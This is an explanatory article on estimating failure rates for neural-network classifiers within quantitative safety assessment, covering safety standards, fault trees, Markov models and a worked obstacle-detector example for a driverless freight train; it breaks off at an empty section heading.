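# Estimating Failure Rates for Learned Classifiers in Model-Based Safety Engineering

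## Hazards, target rates and learned classifiers

In quantitative safety assessment, engineers estimate how often a system will become dangerous and compare the estimate with a limit set by a regulator or standards body. Makers of aircraft, trains, cars and chemical plants do this before a design enters service, because they cannot wait for enough accidents to measure the rate directly. Engineers model the system as a set of components, find a failure probability for each one and combine the probabilities, often with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous state back to combinations of component failures.

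The failure probabilities of relays, sensors and processors come from laboratory tests and service records. Some newer systems also contain a learned classifier, usually a neural network, which sorts camera images or other inputs into classes and learns its behaviour from labelled examples instead of following a written design. The calculation needs a failure probability for the classifier too, but it is much less clear how to obtain one.

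### Hazards, risks and failures

Much of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. Railways and other industries derive their own standards from it. IEC 61508 defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. In practice, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. For example, it is a hazard if a detector reports a clear track while a lorry stands on the rails, whether or not the train hits the lorry. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

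IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and tolerable risk as risk that is acceptable given "the current values of society". Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that this makes German roads safe by definition, because people kept driving on them even though more than 5,000 people a year were dying there. The objection has merit, but the definition is right to treat the acceptable level of risk as a social choice that engineers take as an input.

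Some safety functions work continuously, while others act only when a demand occurs, such as an encounter with an obstacle. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of time, while a probability of failure on demand is the chance of failure each time a demand occurs. Converting one into the other requires the frequency of demands. A function that fails once in 1,000 demands will fail about once in 1,000 years if it faces one demand a year, but about every 17 minutes if it faces one a second.

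Engineers also separate failures by cause. A random hardware failure comes from wear or chance in a physical part, as when a capacitor ages or radiation upsets a memory cell. Nobody can predict when a particular capacitor will fail, but among a million of them the number of failures per hour is steady enough to measure. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in specification, design or training, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, defines it as having a cause that "can only be eliminated by a change of the design" or of something similar, such as the documentation. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) quotes that definition and gives the example of two threads of a program wrongly accessing the same variable at the same moment. Replacing the computer does not help, because the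 new one runs the same program. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) points out that all software faults are systematic because software does not wear out. Engineers disagree about whether systematic failures have a rate at all.

### From severity to a number

The more serious a consequence is, the rarer it must be. Standards set numerical targets for this in different ways, and the targets do not all cover the same failures.

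Aviation ranks failure conditions by severity, from those with no safety effect to catastrophic ones, which would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large airplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", with an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour or less. A condition that would seriously injure or kill a small number of people may have a probability of up to about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

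The target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority assumed that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes. The authority then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the rate equally among them. The target rests on round numbers, but the FAA still uses it because aircraft built to it, with other safeguards, have had an acceptable record.

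Those other safeguards matter because the FAA applies the number only to "statistically controllable" contributors. It classes mistakes in requirements, design and implementation as errors, which may cause failures but are not failures themselves. Developers of complex systems deal with errors through development assurance, a planned set of reviews and checks that becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences get worse. Meeting the one-in-a-billion target also does not excuse a design in which one broken part can bring the airplane down, because the guidance rules out such designs however unlikely the break is.

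IEC 61508 sets reliability targets for safety functions, which are added to equipment to control specific risks. Engineers estimate the risk without the function and compare it with the tolerable risk. The gap determines how reliable the function must be, and this required reliability is classed as one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). In the table below, the hourly bands follow Ladkin and the limits per demand follow *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020).

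| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Dangerous failures per demand (rare use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | at most 10⁻⁴ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | at most 10⁻³ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | at most 10⁻² |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | at most 10⁻¹ |

The hourly limits and the per-demand limits agree at roughly one demand a year. A SIL 3 function that fails once in 1,000 demands and receives one demand a year fails about once in 1,000 years, or close to 10⁻⁷ per hour. The per-demand limits are far too lenient for a function that receives demands every day.

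Only dangerous failures count towards these figures, meaning those that could leave the safety function in a hazardous state or unable to work. The figures formally cover such failures whatever their cause, but in practice engineers apply them to random faults. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) notes that existing standards set no probabilistic targets for software, on the grounds that software fails systematically. It adds that leftover systematic faults still raise the real failure rate. For software, the SIL determines which development techniques the standard recommends. Ladkin objects that nobody has ever shown that a particular technique produces a particular failure rate.

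Car makers derive a target by rating each hazardous event on severity (how bad the harm would be), exposure (how often the driving situation comes up) and controllability (how well the people involved could still avert the harm), as *Risk Management Core* (2023) describes. Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. At level D the hardware target in ISO 26262 is 10 FIT, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). One FIT ("failure in time") is one failure in a billion hours, so 10 FIT is 10⁻⁸ per hour. Levels B and C allow 100 FIT. Engineers divide the allowance among the hardware components, so if the electronic control unit accounts for 3 FIT at level D, the other hardware has 7 FIT to share.

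This is the narrowest of the three targets because it covers only random hardware failures. ISO states in the scope of the hardware part that the document does not address nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing in it has broken. If a camera system overlooks a pedestrian while all its chips are working correctly, the miss does not count towards its 10 FIT target. For software, the ASIL sets how much rigour developers must show. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives the example of error handling, where level C calls for graceful degradation and level D also calls for independent parallel redundancy.

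New editions of both standards are in preparation. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The next edition of ISO 26262 was a working draft in March, according to ISS's *ISO/WD 26262-1.2*.

### Training and scoring a classifier

A neural network for detecting obstacles is a long series of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes the pixels of an image and computes a score, for example between 0 for a clear track and 1 for an obstacle. Developers start with a large collection of images that people have labelled. For object recognition, the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how a person draws a box around each object in the image and assigns a class to its contents.

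A training program then runs the images through the network, measures how far each score is from its label, and adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. After many passes through the collection, most scores agree with the labels, and the developers freeze the weights. Nobody writes down what an obstacle looks like, so the examples stand in for a specification. The National Academies report calls this specification permanently incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input.

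To score the network, developers run it on labelled images that they kept out of training. They treat the labels as ground truth, the answers that count as correct, and choose a threshold above which a score means "obstacle". Suppose that the test set has 1,000 images with an obstacle and 9,000 of clear track, and that the network misses 4% of the obstacles and raises an alarm on 1% of the clear images. (These counts are invented for illustration.)

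| | Obstacle present | Track clear |
|---|---|---|
| Network reports an obstacle | 960 hits | 90 false alarms |
| Network reports a clear track | 40 misses | 8,910 correct all-clears |

The network classifies 98.7% of the images correctly, but this figure is a poor measure of safety. It depends heavily on how many of the images contain obstacles. With 100 obstacle images and 9,900 clear ones, the same network would be right on nearly 99% and would still miss 4 obstacles in every 100. A miss, or false negative, can end in a collision, whereas a false alarm stops a train unnecessarily. Developers can trade misses for false alarms by lowering the threshold, which catches more obstacles but also halts more trains on empty track.

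The National Academies report gives several reasons for such mistakes. Objects may be far away or half hidden by fog, the training images may have gaps, and some labels are wrong. Training also favours common cases over rare ones. A network can also rely on irrelevant features. For example, one meant to tell bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for a bear.

That last case shows that a misclassification is a systematic failure. A network with frozen weights normally gives the same answer to the same image every time, so if it mistakes a photograph of a dog in the snow for a bear, it will do so again, and so will every copy of it. The 4% in the example is the share of obstacle images in the test that the network gets wrong, and it applies in service only if the obstacles there resemble those in the test. The aviation, general and automotive targets, as engineers normally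 apply them, do not cover systematic failures.

### An obstacle detector on a freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) provides an example with usable numbers. A driverless freight train runs at up to 120 km/h on an open railway network, where vehicles and other obstacles can get onto the track. Cameras film the track ahead, and a detector signals to the train's control system whether there is an obstacle. The hazard is that the detector reports "no obstacle" when there is one.

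The tolerable rate for this hazard is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3. Gleirscher and colleagues justify it by noting that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. European railway standards at the time set no rate for driverless operation on open lines, and the researchers expected the eventual official rate to be no stricter. For a single train running around the clock, 10⁻⁷ per hour means one dangerous miss in about 1,140 years. A fleet of 1,000 such trains would have slightly less than one a year.

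The detector faces two demands a day, or 2/24 per hour. The original analysis also counts periods of degraded images, such as dense fog, among the demands, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if every demand is an obstacle and the detector makes one decision about each. Then:

hazard rate = demands per hour × probability of a miss per demand

With the hazard rate at its limit, the largest allowable miss probability is

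10⁻⁷ ÷ (2/24) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶

or about 1.2 misses per million demands. At two demands a day, one train would need nearly 1,400 years to meet a million obstacles. The requirement is also more than 800 times stricter than the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻³ per demand, which suits functions that face a demand once a year or less.

A detector that misses 4% of obstacles, like the one in the table, gives

0.04 × (2/24) ≈ 0.0033 per hour

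which is one dangerous miss about every 300 hours, or every twelve and a half days. That is some 33,000 times the tolerable rate. The 4% is an assumption, though not an especially harsh one. Gleirscher and colleagues concluded from results published by 2023 that neither trained networks nor conventional image processing would get below 2%, and at 2% the interval is still only 600 hours. A detector ten times better than the one in the table, missing 0.4% of obstacles, would produce a dangerous miss about every four months of continuous running, more than 3,000 times too often.

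## Calculating a system's failure rate from its components

The freight train calculation allocated the whole tolerable hazard rate to the classifier. A complete obstacle detector also contains cameras, processors and other hardware, whose dangerous failures count towards the same limit. Engineers have to know how much of the limit these hardware failures account for before they can work out how many obstacles the classifier may miss.

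Engineers first identify the hazards, then pass requirements down to the components, list the ways each component can fail, and build a model that connects those failures to the hazards. They then calculate a rate from the model and compare it with the limit. If the rate is too high, they change the design and repeat the analysis.

The usual model is the fault tree. According to Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey *Fault Tree Analysis*, Bell Labs introduced it in the early 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile. Other industries were slow to follow. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) reports that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from doing such calculations until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry took them up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

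### From hazards to component requirements

A common way to find hazards is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry. A team of specialists combines guide words such as "no" or "insufficient" with the things that flow through the plant, such as coolant, and considers what each combination would cause. For the train's detector, combining "no" with "obstacle report" gives the hazard that the detector signals a clear track when an obstacle is ahead.

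Each hazard creates a safety requirement, which engineers divide among the components. The SESAME Project's *D4.1 Safety Analysis Concept and Methodology for EDDI development* (2021), a report on the safety of multi-robot systems, gives the example of a fire warning system with a heat sensor, a smoke detector and an alarm. Suppose the hazard "no warning of fire" has the automotive integrity level ASIL C. The alarm has to meet level C by itself, because its failure alone causes the hazard. The heat sensor and the smoke detector can share the requirement, because either one can trigger the alarm.

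For such sharing, developers count level A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and the levels of the independent components must add up to the required level. One sensor at level A and one at level B are enough for level C. On the SESAME Project's illustrative cost scale, that pair costs 11 units, while a single sensor at level C costs 100. The sums apply only to the levels, because a step from one level to the next does not correspond to a fixed change in the failure rate. Levels B and C, for example, share one hardware target.

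Numerical limits are easier to divide among components, because if each component can cause the hazard alone, the hazard's rate is approximately the sum of the components' failure rates.

### Failure modes

A component can usually fail in several ways, called failure modes, and only some of them are dangerous. If a camera on the train stops sending pictures, the control system can detect this and stop the train. If the camera keeps sending an old picture of empty track, the failure may stay hidden until the next inspection. Typical failure modes are a missing output, an unwanted output, an output at the wrong time and an output with the wrong value.

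Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is the standard way to list components' failure modes. Engineers take one component at a time, write down its failure modes and trace the effect of each. They often score each failure mode for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to set priorities. In the SESAME Project's example, a smoke detector with a faulty sensor scores 8 × 3 × 6 = 144, and a heat sensor with the same fault scores 8 × 3 × 4 = 96. The scores are ranks on a scale, so their product is not a probability and engineers cannot use it to calculate a failure rate.

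FMEA also considers failures one by one, but redundant systems fail through combinations of failures. A system with 100 failure modes has 4,950 possible pairs, far too many to study by hand.

For a classifier, the obvious dangerous failure mode is a missed obstacle, although it takes further work to decide which outputs count as one.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree starts with the hazard, which engineers call the top event. Below it they write the events that could cause it directly, then the causes of those events, and so on down to basic events, which they do not break down further. Gates connect the levels. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one input does.

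*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) describes a safety function that detects a dangerous condition along two separate paths and contains it with two valves. One path consists of two sensors and a logic unit, and the other consists of a third sensor and a relay. A path works only if all its components work. Either path is enough to detect the danger and either valve is enough to contain it, so the function fails if both paths fail or if both valves fail.

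To find the combinations of failures that cause the system to fail, a program starts with the top gate and repeatedly replaces each gate with its inputs until only basic events remain. It writes the inputs of an OR gate on separate lines and keeps the inputs of an AND gate together on one line. The path with three components can fail in three ways and the path with two components in two ways, which makes six pairs, and the two valves failing together make a seventh.

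These seven pairs are the minimal cut sets of the tree. A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if no part of it would do so alone. Each pair contains two events, so no single failure can cause the top event.

Cut sets can reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in a fault tree diagram. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a computer that can run on either of two processors. Both processors use the same power supply, so its failure appears twice in the tree, once under each processor. If the power supply fails while the computer is in use, the computer fails too.

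### The AND and OR formulas

For two events A and B, the probability that both occur is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If the events are independent, the occurrence of A does not change the probability of B, and the formula becomes

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

For an OR gate, the formula is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term corrects for counting twice the cases where both events occur. When the inputs are independent, it is often easier to calculate the probability that none occurs and subtract it from 1. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, three independent failures with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 feed an AND gate, whose output has probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.012. An OR gate combines this output with another failure of probability 0.1, so the top event has probability 1 − (1 − 0.012)(1 − 0.1) = 0.1108.

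Working upwards from gate to gate like this gives the wrong answer if the same event appears in two places. Suppose both inputs of an AND gate are the same event, with probability 0.1. The output also has probability 0.1, but multiplying the inputs gives 0.01. Engineers avoid this mistake by calculating the probability of each minimal cut set, in which every event appears only once, and adding the results.

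The sum is too high because it counts more than once the cases in which two cut sets occur together. The excess is negligible when failures are rare, but with ten independent cut sets of probability 0.1 each, the sum is 1 and the true value is 0.65.

In Jahanian's example, the probabilities of the seven cut sets add up to about a 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ chance that the function is out of order at any given moment. The pair of valves accounts for 95% of this, so better sensors would barely reduce it.

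### The hardware of the freight train

Now suppose the train's obstacle detector has two camera channels and a voter that reports an obstacle if either channel does, as in the design by Gleirscher and colleagues. The failure figures here are invented for illustration. Each channel's hardware fails undetected 10⁻⁵ times per hour. Mechanics inspect both channels every 100 hours and repair any failures. The voter wrongly reports a clear track on 1 demand in 10 million. Classification counts as one more component, and its miss probability is still to be determined.

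The hazard can then occur if both camera channels have failed, if the voter fails, or if the classifier misses the obstacle. The first two are hardware failures.

The cameras' failure rate is given per hour, but the calculation needs the probability that they are out of order when an obstacle appears. If a channel worked at the last inspection, the probability that it has failed t hours later is about 10⁻⁵ × t. This probability rises from zero just after the inspection to 10⁻³ just before the next, and averages 5 × 10⁻⁴. Lundteigen and Rausand describe such an average in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* as the mean fraction of the test interval that the equipment spends out of order.

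For both channels to have failed after t hours, the probability is (10⁻⁵ × t)². Its average over the 100 hours is

(10⁻⁵ × 100)² ÷ 3 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁷

Multiplying the two averages of 5 × 10⁻⁴ gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is too low because the mechanics inspect both channels at the same time, so both are most likely to be in a failed state towards the end of the interval. Jahanian also multiplies the averages and obtains 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the pair of valves, but the correct figure is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ if technicians test both valves together. On the train, inspecting the channels 50 hours apart would reduce the probability that both have failed to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷.

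Adding the voter and multiplying by two demands a day gives the hardware's share of the hazard rate:

(3.3 × 10⁻⁷ + 1.0 × 10⁻⁷) × (2/24) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

| | Per demand | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Both camera channels failed | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Voter fails | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| All hardware | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Left for the classifier | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Tolerable limit | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |

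The classifier is therefore allowed to miss at most about 7.7 obstacles in 10 million, instead of the 12 in 10 million allowed if the hardware were perfect. A 4% miss rate is about 52,000 times the lower limit.

The hardware result depends strongly on the design and the inspection interval. With a single camera channel, the hazard rate from the camera alone would be 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 400 times the limit. The probability of a double failure grows with the square of the inspection interval. If mechanics inspected the cameras every 200 hours, the cameras would cause 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, which would leave no allowance for classifier failures.

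### Deriving the tree from the design

A real system can have thousands of basic events, and a fault tree drawn by hand goes out of date whenever the design changes. In model-based safety analysis, engineers attach failure information to the design model, and software derives the fault tree from it.

Component fault trees are one way to calculate a system's failure rate from its components. Each component gets its own small fault tree, with ports through which failures enter and leave. When engineers connect the components as in the design, the small trees join into a large one. *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021) illustrates this with two processors that share a power supply. Both processors are the same type of component, so engineers need to describe its failures only once. The power supply appears once in the model, connected to each processor, so nobody can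 mistake it for two independent supplies.

*ArChes* (2021) notes that engineers can convert every component fault tree into an ordinary one and that the two have the same expressive power. Component fault trees are easier to maintain and reuse, but both kinds give the same probabilities.

HiP-HOPS, a tool that researchers have developed since the late 1990s, builds the tree from rules about each component. The SESAME Project shows how it works for an electric motor with a controller, a sensor and a power supply. Engineers write down what causes each wrong output:

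- The motor delivers no power if it breaks, if it gets no electricity or if it gets no control signal.
- The controller sends no signal if it breaks, if it gets no electricity, or if the sensor reading is missing or wrong.
- The power supply delivers nothing if it breaks or if the mains supply fails.
- The sensor gives no reading if it breaks and a wrong reading if it is out of alignment.

The tool starts from the hazard "no power from the motor on demand" and follows the connections backwards, replacing each missing or wrong input with its causes. The power supply appears twice, through the motor and through the controller, so the tool removes the duplicate. Six minimal cut sets remain, each with a single event: failure of the motor, the controller, the power supply, the mains or the sensor, and misalignment of the sensor. A failure can change form as it spreads through the system. Misalignment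 makes the sensor give a wrong reading, which causes the controller to send no signal, so the motor does not turn.

Fault tree tools reliably work out which combinations of component failures in a model would make the system fail. In *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020), a component fault tree gave the same minimal cut sets (the smallest such combinations) as HiP-HOPS and the commercial program Fault-Tree+. But this agreement doesn't show whether the engineers left any causes out of the model.

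Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, extended component fault trees to learned components. Besides ordinary failures, the extended trees include "deficiencies", each of which combines a weakness of the function with a condition that triggers it. For example, a detector might perform poorly in low light, and dusk would trigger that weakness. Zeller tried this on a small rover that brakes automatically, using a neural network to detect pedestrians and ultrasound to measure distances. The trees showed which combinations of failures and deficiencies could lead to a collision or an unintended stop, but not how likely these were. Zeller lists quantifying deficiencies as an open point because no approach for it was available yet. A learned classifier can thus be added to the tree quite easily, but without a failure probability.

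### Markov models and probabilistic model checking

An ordinary fault tree records which failures combine, but not the order in which they happen or how one affects the next. Engineers who need this information can use a Markov model, which consists of the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. These rates depend only on the current state.

The model of the train's cameras has three states: both channels working, one failed and both failed. The system moves from the first to the second at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, because either channel can fail, and from the second to the third at 10⁻⁵ per hour. Each inspection returns the system to the first state. The average probability of finding both channels failed is again 3.3 × 10⁻⁷.

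Suppose, however, that the surviving channel has to work harder and its failure rate doubles. In the Markov model, engineers change the second rate to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the result doubles to 6.7 × 10⁻⁷. A fault tree with one fixed probability for each channel cannot represent this dependence.

Markov models grow quickly as components are added. Twenty components that either work or fail have more than a million joint states, so some tools use Markov models only for the components that need them and fault trees for the rest. The SESAME Project warns that this combination cannot handle an event that appears in several places, such as the failure of a shared power supply.

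With probabilistic model checking, engineers describe the system as a small program, and a tool works out its states and calculates the probability of reaching a dangerous one. Gleirscher and colleagues did this for a detector module with two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. Their program follows an obstacle through sensing, perception, communication and voting, with a possible fault at each stage. They left the two perception error probabilities as variables, so the tool returned a formula instead of a number. In their example, the result was essentially the product of these two probabilities, and sensor and voter faults had no significant effect. The product is correct only if the two channels err independently.

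Model checkers can also search for minimal cut sets. The tool FSAP adds faults to a model of the working system, for example by letting a bit flip to the wrong value, and determines which faults lead to the hazard. *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (2017) reports work that fully automates this search. In *Qualitative and Quantitative Formal Model-Based Safety Analysis*, Güdemann (2011) devised a language in which one model covers the system, its possible faults and its physical surroundings. A translator passes the model to one program that calculates probabilities and another that does the logical analysis. One of Güdemann's case studies is a railway crossing that trains close by radio. Models of this kind need so much detail that engineers can usually build them only late in a project.

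### Allocating a rate and estimating one

The number beside a basic event may be an allocation, which is how often the component is allowed to fail if the system is to meet its limit, or an estimate of how often it actually fails, based on tests or service records. The train's figure of 7.7 misses in 10 million demands is an allocation, so it does not depend on how well the classifier performs.

The two are easy to confuse when they appear in the same fault tree. In *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai and Kantarci (2025) built a fault tree for collisions of a self-driving car, with 29 basic events that include "misclassification" and "failure to detect existing objects". They limited the whole tree to 100 FIT (failures per billion hours), the ASIL B limit for hardware, which they say applies only "notionally" to software and other causes. They assigned rates to the basic events at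 random within this total. They then converted the tree into a Bayesian network, a model of conditional probabilities that can also be used to infer the likely causes of an accident. They repeated the procedure about ten times.

Perception received 46.06 FIT, external factors such as weather and cyberattacks 18.93, decision-making 18.85 and motion control 16.16. Dai and Kantarci conclude that perception failures contribute most to collision risk.

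The method cannot support that conclusion. The four figures add up to 100 because the limit was 100. In this tree, 18 of the basic events can cause a collision alone, and 8 of those belong to perception. Perception's 46.06 FIT is the sum of those eight rates. If 18 events receive random rates of similar size, the subsystem with 8 of them will get about 44% of the total, regardless of how the real car performs. Splitting "misclassification" into separate events for pedestrians, cyclists and cars would make perception look worse without any change to the car.

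Dai and Kantarci also checked that the fault tree and the Bayesian network gave the same collision probability, 0.001 over 10,000 hours. That probability is 100 FIT multiplied by the time, so the check confirms the conversion but not the failure rates.

The figures make more sense as targets, which is how Dai and Kantarci describe them elsewhere in the paper. The figure for misclassification is 6.56 FIT, which allows one failure in about 152 million hours, or some 17,400 years, of continuous driving. Dai and Kantarci offer no test results to suggest that any classifier comes close to that rate.

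### What the calculation assumes

The calculated failure rate can include only the failure modes that somebody has thought of. Güdemann cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software errors led to three deaths and three severe injuries between 1985 and 1987. Its original safety analysis had not considered software at all. Modern analyses also leave things out, though more openly. Gleirscher and colleagues require the ordinary hardware and software to be developed to the strictest integrity level, so they assume that no design or programming faults remain in it. This assumption does not cover misclassifications.

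The rates must also be stable. A constant rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour means a camera with ten years of service is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Where parts wear out, engineers can use a rate that changes with age if they have the data. The conditions of use must also match those under which the rates were estimated. The first Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, used software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew a different trajectory, a variable overflowed, and the rocket destroyed itself.

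Finally, the model must include every important dependence between components. Engineers can add a shared cause to a fault tree as a separate basic event, as Ruijters and Stoelinga explain, but they have to find it by expert judgement because the tree does not show it. Omitting even a rare shared cause can make the calculated failure rate far too low. Suppose that 1% of the train's camera failures come from a cause that disables both channels at once, such as a faulty batch of parts. These double failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour and stay hidden for 50 hours on average, so the probability that both channels are out of order rises by 5 × 10⁻⁶. This adds 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, which is more than four times the whole limit and about fifteen times the figure for two independent camera failures.

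## Whether software and learned models have failure rates

The fault tree for the freight train includes the classifier's miss probability, and engineers can calculate how small that probability must be. Some safety engineers argue that a trained network is software and software has no failure rate, so no such probability exists. This dispute is older than neural networks. Its outcome affects whether developers must measure how often a classifier errs or only show how carefully they built it.

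### Systematic faults and random inputs

The argument against assigning software a failure rate is based on the fact that software does not wear out. If a program that used to work fails, the fault was already there and only the input has changed. On this view, engineers should concentrate on preventing faults during development instead of estimating how often the remaining ones cause failures.

In aviation, safety assessors treat only hardware as subject to random failure, and the reliability of software is "not quantified per se", according to Issue 2 of the Concept Paper on machine learning from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. If developers have followed a recognised method, assessors usually accept that the risk from remaining errors is low enough. The calculation then includes the failure rates of the computer and the signals it receives, but not of the program.

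The case for a number starts from the inputs. Suppose a payroll program crashes on 29 February and works on every other day. Nothing in the program is random, but if somebody runs it on a day picked at random from a four-year cycle, it fails with probability 1 in 1,461. More generally, let F be the set of inputs that produce a wrong result, and let q(x) be the probability that input x comes up in use. The probability of failure on one run is

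p = sum of q(x) over all x in F

If runs are independent, occur λ times per hour, and each fail with probability p, the program fails λ × p times per hour on average. The formula applies even to a deterministic program that never wears out, as long as its inputs occur with stable probabilities.

The payroll program also shows the limits of this argument. In an office that runs it every day, it crashes once every four years on a known date, rather than with a 1 in 1,461 chance each morning. The failure probability therefore depends on how people use the program as well as on the program itself.

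Even engineers who accept the formula may doubt that it is very useful for ordinary software. Developers correct the faults they find, so F contains mostly inputs nobody knows about, and p is hard to estimate. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 partly accommodates both views, since it recommends development techniques but also includes a non-binding annex describing a probabilistic method for programs already in use.

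### The dispute applied to a fixed network

The obstacle detector that missed 40 of 1,000 obstacle images will miss the same 40 again if its weights are frozen, apart from rare cases where a different processor rounds a borderline score differently. These failures are systematic, as the first side says.

If the developers instead collect 1,000 new obstacle images under the same conditions, the number of misses will vary, usually between 28 and 52 for a true miss probability of 4%. The variation comes entirely from which images they happen to collect, but the trains also meet obstacles that nobody selected in advance. So the network does have a miss probability for a stated pattern of use, as the second side says.

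That probability changes with the pattern of use. Suppose the network misses 2% of obstacles by day and 12% after dark. If 80% of encounters happen by day, the overall figure is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%

If a winter timetable moves half of the encounters into darkness, the figure rises to 7%. At two obstacles a day, the average time between dangerous misses falls from twelve and a half days to about a week, even though the network is unchanged. A capacitor's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, such as the temperature, but engineers have long experience of such effects on capacitors and know much less about which images a network will misclassify.

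A fixed network can have both systematic failures and a failure probability, so the two sides are right about different things. It is harder to settle whether careful development can replace an estimate of that probability. For ordinary code this is at least plausible, because a programmer who finds a wrong output can usually find the faulty line and correct it. Developers of a classifier can follow every step of a good process and still end up with a network that they know will miss 4% of obstacles. If they entered it in the train's fault tree as perfect, they would leave out a contribution more than 90,000 times as large as that of all the hardware.

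The usual process also fits a network poorly. Under DO-178C, the aviation standard for software, developers trace each requirement through the design to the code and back again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that they cannot do this for a network's weights, which come from training and are not specified by any requirement. A network with frozen weights does meet the standard's assumption that the same input always gives the same output, although the paper argues that networks violate it.

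Supporters of failure rates for software sometimes misread aviation's record too. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that AI regulation lacks verifiable risk thresholds and presents the certification of traditional aviation software as an example to follow, citing the limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for functions such as flight control. Aviation does set that limit, but assessors do not calculate how much the software contributes to the failure rate. The precedent therefore supports a numerical limit for the whole system, but it doesn't show that anyone has measured software against such a limit.

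### The split in the aviation committee

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is writing an aviation standard for machine learning. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a system safety mailing list, reported that committee members were discussing whether a machine learning model has failure modes and failure rates at all. The subject was already controversial, and opinion divided just as it does over conventional software.

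Pai also accused EASA of contradicting itself. EASA's draft guidance accepted that learned models have failure modes and failure rates, while EASA held that other software has neither. The draft became Issue 2 of the Concept Paper in 2024, and the final text largely supports the charge. EASA states there that nobody quantifies the reliability of software, then a few pages later asks developers of learned components to obtain "empirical probabilities of each failure mode" that matters to the safety assessment.

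But the contradiction is less direct than Pai suggests. EASA describes how assessors treat conventional software, but doesn't claim that such software has no failure probability. For the learned component, it asks for the probability that a failure mode occurs, which engineers can convert to an hourly rate only if they know how often the component has to act. Still, EASA needs a reason for treating the two kinds of software differently.

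EASA's reason is that the "statistical nature" and complexity of machine learning bring new sources of uncertainty. This is only partly convincing, since a frozen network is as repeatable as other software and ordinary programs can be very complex too. A better reason is that a trained network usually still makes enough errors for testers to count. EASA concedes in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further investigation.

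The guidance also separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or inconsistent labels. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, for example when the training images include no obstacles in snow. EASA wants developers to assess, sometimes quantitatively, how aleatory uncertainty affects the system, and to deal with epistemic uncertainty through a disciplined learning process. This resembles the older division between random and systematic failures.

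A test score mixes the two. Of the detector's 40 misses, perhaps 15 come from blurred images and 25 from kinds of obstacle that were rare in training. The measured 4% includes all of them, and developers may find it hard to tell which cause led to each miss. Counting only the 15 in the fault tree would be unsafe, because the other 25 endanger the train just as much.

### Hazard contribution modes

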